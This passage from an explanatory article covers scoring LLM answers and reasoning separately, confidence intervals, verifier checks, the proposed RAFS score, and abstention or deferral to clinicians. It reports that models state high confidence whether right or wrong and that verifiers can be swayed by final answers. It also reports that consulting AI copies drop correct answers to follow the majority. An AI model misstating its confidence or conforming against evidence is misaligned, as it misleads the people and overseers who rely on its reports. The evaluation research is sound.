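| Wrong answer | 2 | 48 | 50 |

The answer score is 80%, the reasoning score is 73%, and the flawed share is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The two scores disagree on 22 responses (9%). From the two averages alone, a reader could tell only that the scores disagree on between 7% and 47% of responses.

The 10% is also less precise than it looks. For a share *p* found in *n* cases, the Wilson method, which Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, use for accuracy, gives a 95% confidence interval of

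(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 20 flawed traces out of 200, the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. If a second model had 30 flawed traces out of 200, the difference could easily be due to chance. Finding 80 flawed traces among 800 correct answers would narrow the interval to between 8.1% and 12.3%.

This interval covers only sampling error, and disagreement between graders can create more uncertainty. Uesato and colleagues found a flawed share of 12.4% in one model. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 18% for that figure, while disagreement between the graders gives 2.1% to 22.8%.

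Errors by a model judge widen the range too. Suppose the 20 flags came from a judge that catches 60% of flawed traces and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 9%, with an interval from about 3% to 18%, even if the two rates are known exactly.

The formula also assumes that the responses are independent, but several responses to the same question are not. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested models on four versions of each of 50 medical cases and calculated their intervals by resampling whole cases, which kept the four versions together.

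### What a blended score hides

Some evaluations combine the two scores into one. These three made-up models, each with 100 responses, would get the same average:

| | Correct, sound | Correct, flawed | Wrong, sound | Wrong, flawed | Answer score | Reasoning score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
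| Model C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 80 |

The average score doesn't show that Model B's explanations would mislead a student, or that Model C's answers may have been marked wrong because of a faulty answer key.

Pathak and colleagues found two models that both answered 63.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly, but the quality of their most confident reasoning differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Averaging each model's answer and reasoning scores would shrink the gap to about 8 points and hide which score caused it.

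### Substitutes for the two scores

In ordinary use there is no answer key, so a system needs substitutes for both scores. In place of the answer score, it can ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gets the same answer. A process reward model or model judge can score the steps. A third check, whether the answer follows from the steps, catches cases where the model derives one value and states another.

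A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which concerns a complication of bleeding around the brain, a model's stated confidence averaged about 74 for correct predictions and 73 for wrong ones. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model consistently stated a confidence above 80%, whether its answer was right or wrong. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers were a better indicator of correctness.

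Agreement has a different weakness, because a model can repeat the same answer for inconsistent reasons. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example in which three of four answers mention New York City, but the traces behind them diverge and contain unsupported claims. Their method, RACE, adds up four warning signs:

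- The sampled traces contradict the main one.
- The sampled answers vary.
- The main trace is a poor predictor of the sampled answers.
- Much of the original trace is speculation that plays no part in the final argument.

RACE detected false answers better than the methods they compared it with. They did not test whether it finds flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

Like the model judges described earlier, a verifier may be swayed by the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer and Vu, 2026) proposes two tests for this. One replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the trace unchanged, and the other deletes the steps that announce the answer. If these changes affect the verifier's performance, it was relying on the answer. A developer can run both tests on questions with known answers before using the verifier on questions whose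 answers are unknown.

A substitute that works in one field may fail in another. *EvalQReason* (Freja, Catak and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's word probabilities shifted from step to step. These shifts helped separate right from wrong answers in mathematics but hardly helped in medicine. Even within medicine, *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of uncertainty scores varied by specialty and question type.

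### The Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score

Shukla and colleagues propose combining these checks into a Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which runs from 0 to 100 and needs no answer key. It has four parts:

- **Step validity** combines the average of a verifier's step scores with the lowest one.
- **Support** combines the verifier's estimate that the answer follows from the steps with an experiment. The system changes a key step and checks whether the answer changes as predicted.
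- **Consensus** measures how far 16 further samples agree on the answer.
- **Stability** measures how similar the reasoning is among the samples that give the most common answer.

RAFS is the weighted geometric mean of the four parts, so it is zero if any part is zero. With an ordinary average, three parts at 0.9 and one at zero would still score 68. But the geometric mean can also hide a weak part. With equal weights, three parts at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give a score of 62, and so do four parts at 0.62. The system therefore also reports each part's score.

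It accepts responses above an upper threshold, sends those below a lower one for review or another attempt, and abstains in between. The parts also suggest what to repair:

| Pattern | Likely problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| One step scores badly | An error at that step | Keep the earlier steps and rewrite the rest |
| The steps hold and support the answer, but the samples disagree | A slip in stating the answer | Keep the reasoning and extract the answer again, checking signs, units and rounding |
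| The samples agree, but the steps don't support the answer | Correct answer with flawed reasoning, or a shared mistake | Solve the problem again by another route, without showing the original response |

The circumference response from the first section could fit the last row. A fresh solution would reach 4π from πr², so the answer could be kept, but the explanation would need to be replaced.

RAFS would use an estimated 12 to 25 times as much text as a plain response. It also abstains unless at least two of its changes to key steps pass a validity check. If RAFS tries three changes and each has a 55% chance of passing, it will abstain on 43% of responses for this reason alone. Trying five changes cuts that to 13%. The stability part can also penalise a model for finding two different sound proofs.

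RAFS is still a proposal, and it covers only mathematics. The paper reports no measurements, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The planned study covers 2,400 responses to GSM8K and MATH problems. Annotators will first read each trace with the answer hidden, then uncover the answer and judge whether the steps support it.

### Measured effects of abstaining

Uesato and colleagues let a model decline the questions on which its best solution had the lowest reward model scores. For a model trained on human solutions and paired with a process reward model, declining 30% of questions cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining 50% cut it to 1.5%. These rates show where the errors were, out of 1,000 questions:

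| Questions, ranked by reward model score | Number | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 500 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Middle | 200 | 11 | 6% |
| Lowest | 300 | 122 | 41% |

Even in the lowest group, most answers were right, so abstaining withheld 178 correct answers. At the 30% level, models trained on human solutions cut their errors by a factor of five, compared with three for a model trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the reward model can rely more on the steps when a model's reasoning is sounder.

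In medicine, the benefit of passing questions to a clinician depends heavily on when the system measures agreement. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had three copies of a model answer medical exam questions, read a joint report on their analyses, and vote again. With Qwen3-32B, the final answer was wrong 16.7% of the time. Passing the 20% of questions with the least initial agreement to a clinician lowered the error rate on the rest to 10.2%. Selecting the 20% by the votes cast after consultation lowered it only to 15.5%.

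About 43% of the questions deferred on the initial votes had wrong answers. When the votes were taken after the copies consulted each other, the share was about 22%, not much better than deferring at random. Consultation had made the copies agree, but not necessarily on the correct answer. A copy that alone had the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong answer 59% to 72% of the time. A system should therefore measure agreement before it shows its models each other's reasoning.

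A confidence threshold that works for one model may not suit another. Freyer and colleagues tested 13 decision models, which return a probability for each option, on 1,273 medical questions. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across models.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proposes setting the threshold from labelled examples, using an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose the target is 5% and a threshold accepts 100 of the examples. One error among them gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7%, which meets the target, but two errors give 6.2%, which is too high. The guarantee applies only to questions like those examples.

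Leaving the model to decide whether to abstain is risky. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct option from medical questions and added "I abstain" as an option. Leading models rarely chose to abstain, even when the question was hidden. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that offering an explicit option to abstain did help, more than using a larger model or more elaborate prompts.

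Gathering more information before deciding has had mixed results. Yang and Wu first let Qwen 3.8 27B either diagnose or abstain, then also let it request one more finding or defer to a clinician. The new options prevented 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but also eliminated 43 of its 105 correct ones. The model also misdiagnosed some other cases, so the rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. Even when it had all the available evidence, it requested more half the time.

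A second model doesn't always help either. Of the 1,218 prompts in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a larger general model got 37 right that a small specialised model got wrong, but got 100 wrong that the small model got right. A perfect rule for choosing between them could therefore add at most 3 percentage points to the small model's accuracy. For one version of the small model, handing the 10% of prompts it was least confident about to the larger model lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

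These studies measure wrong answers, not the share of accepted answers with flawed reasoning. The closest evidence comes from Pathak and colleagues, who compared the most confident half of each model's traces with the most confident tenth. From the half to the tenth, the average reasoning score rose from 85.7 to 88.5 for one model but fell from 81.5 to 69.7 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Yet 79.3% of Phi-4-Reasoning's answers in that tenth were correct, the highest accuracy of the nine models. A confidence filter can therefore keep correct answers while selecting worse reasoning.

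### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a flagged response pays when

chance that the flag is right × harm avoided > cost of the review

The chance that a flag is right depends on how common flaws are. If a share *q* of responses are flawed, and the grader has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, that chance is *dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*)). Suppose a review costs $10 and the grader again has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

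| Out of 1,000 responses | Rare flaw (1%) | Common flaw (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed responses that the grader flags | 6 | 120 |
| Sound responses that it flags | 50 | 40 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 11% | 75% |
| Harm per flaw that justifies reviewing flagged responses | $93 | $13 |
| Harm per flaw that justifies reviewing the others too | $2,360 | $105 |

If each flaw does $50 of harm, reviewing the flagged responses is worth the cost when the flaw is common but not when it is rare. If a flaw could lead to a serious drug error costing many thousands of dollars, a person should review every response in both cases. The break-even figures double if reviewers notice only half of the flaws, because only the harm they prevent counts. The harm may also be small when the answer is correct and nobody relies on the explanation.

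The same rule applies to abstaining. If a teacher could handle each declined question for $10, having Uesato and colleagues' model decline the 300 lowest-scoring questions would save money once a wrong answer cost more than about $25. Declining the next 200 would save money only if a wrong answer cost more than about $175.

Comparing the cost of reviews with the savings from catching problems can also help in choosing a grader. The rates that Kohli and colleagues report imply that physicians found problems in about 145 of 305 segments of clinical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, flagged about 75 segments, 59 of them correctly. The best version of their method flagged about 169, 93 of them correctly. That method found 34 more problems but required 94 more reviews. At $10 a review, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if each additional problem caught saves more than about $28.
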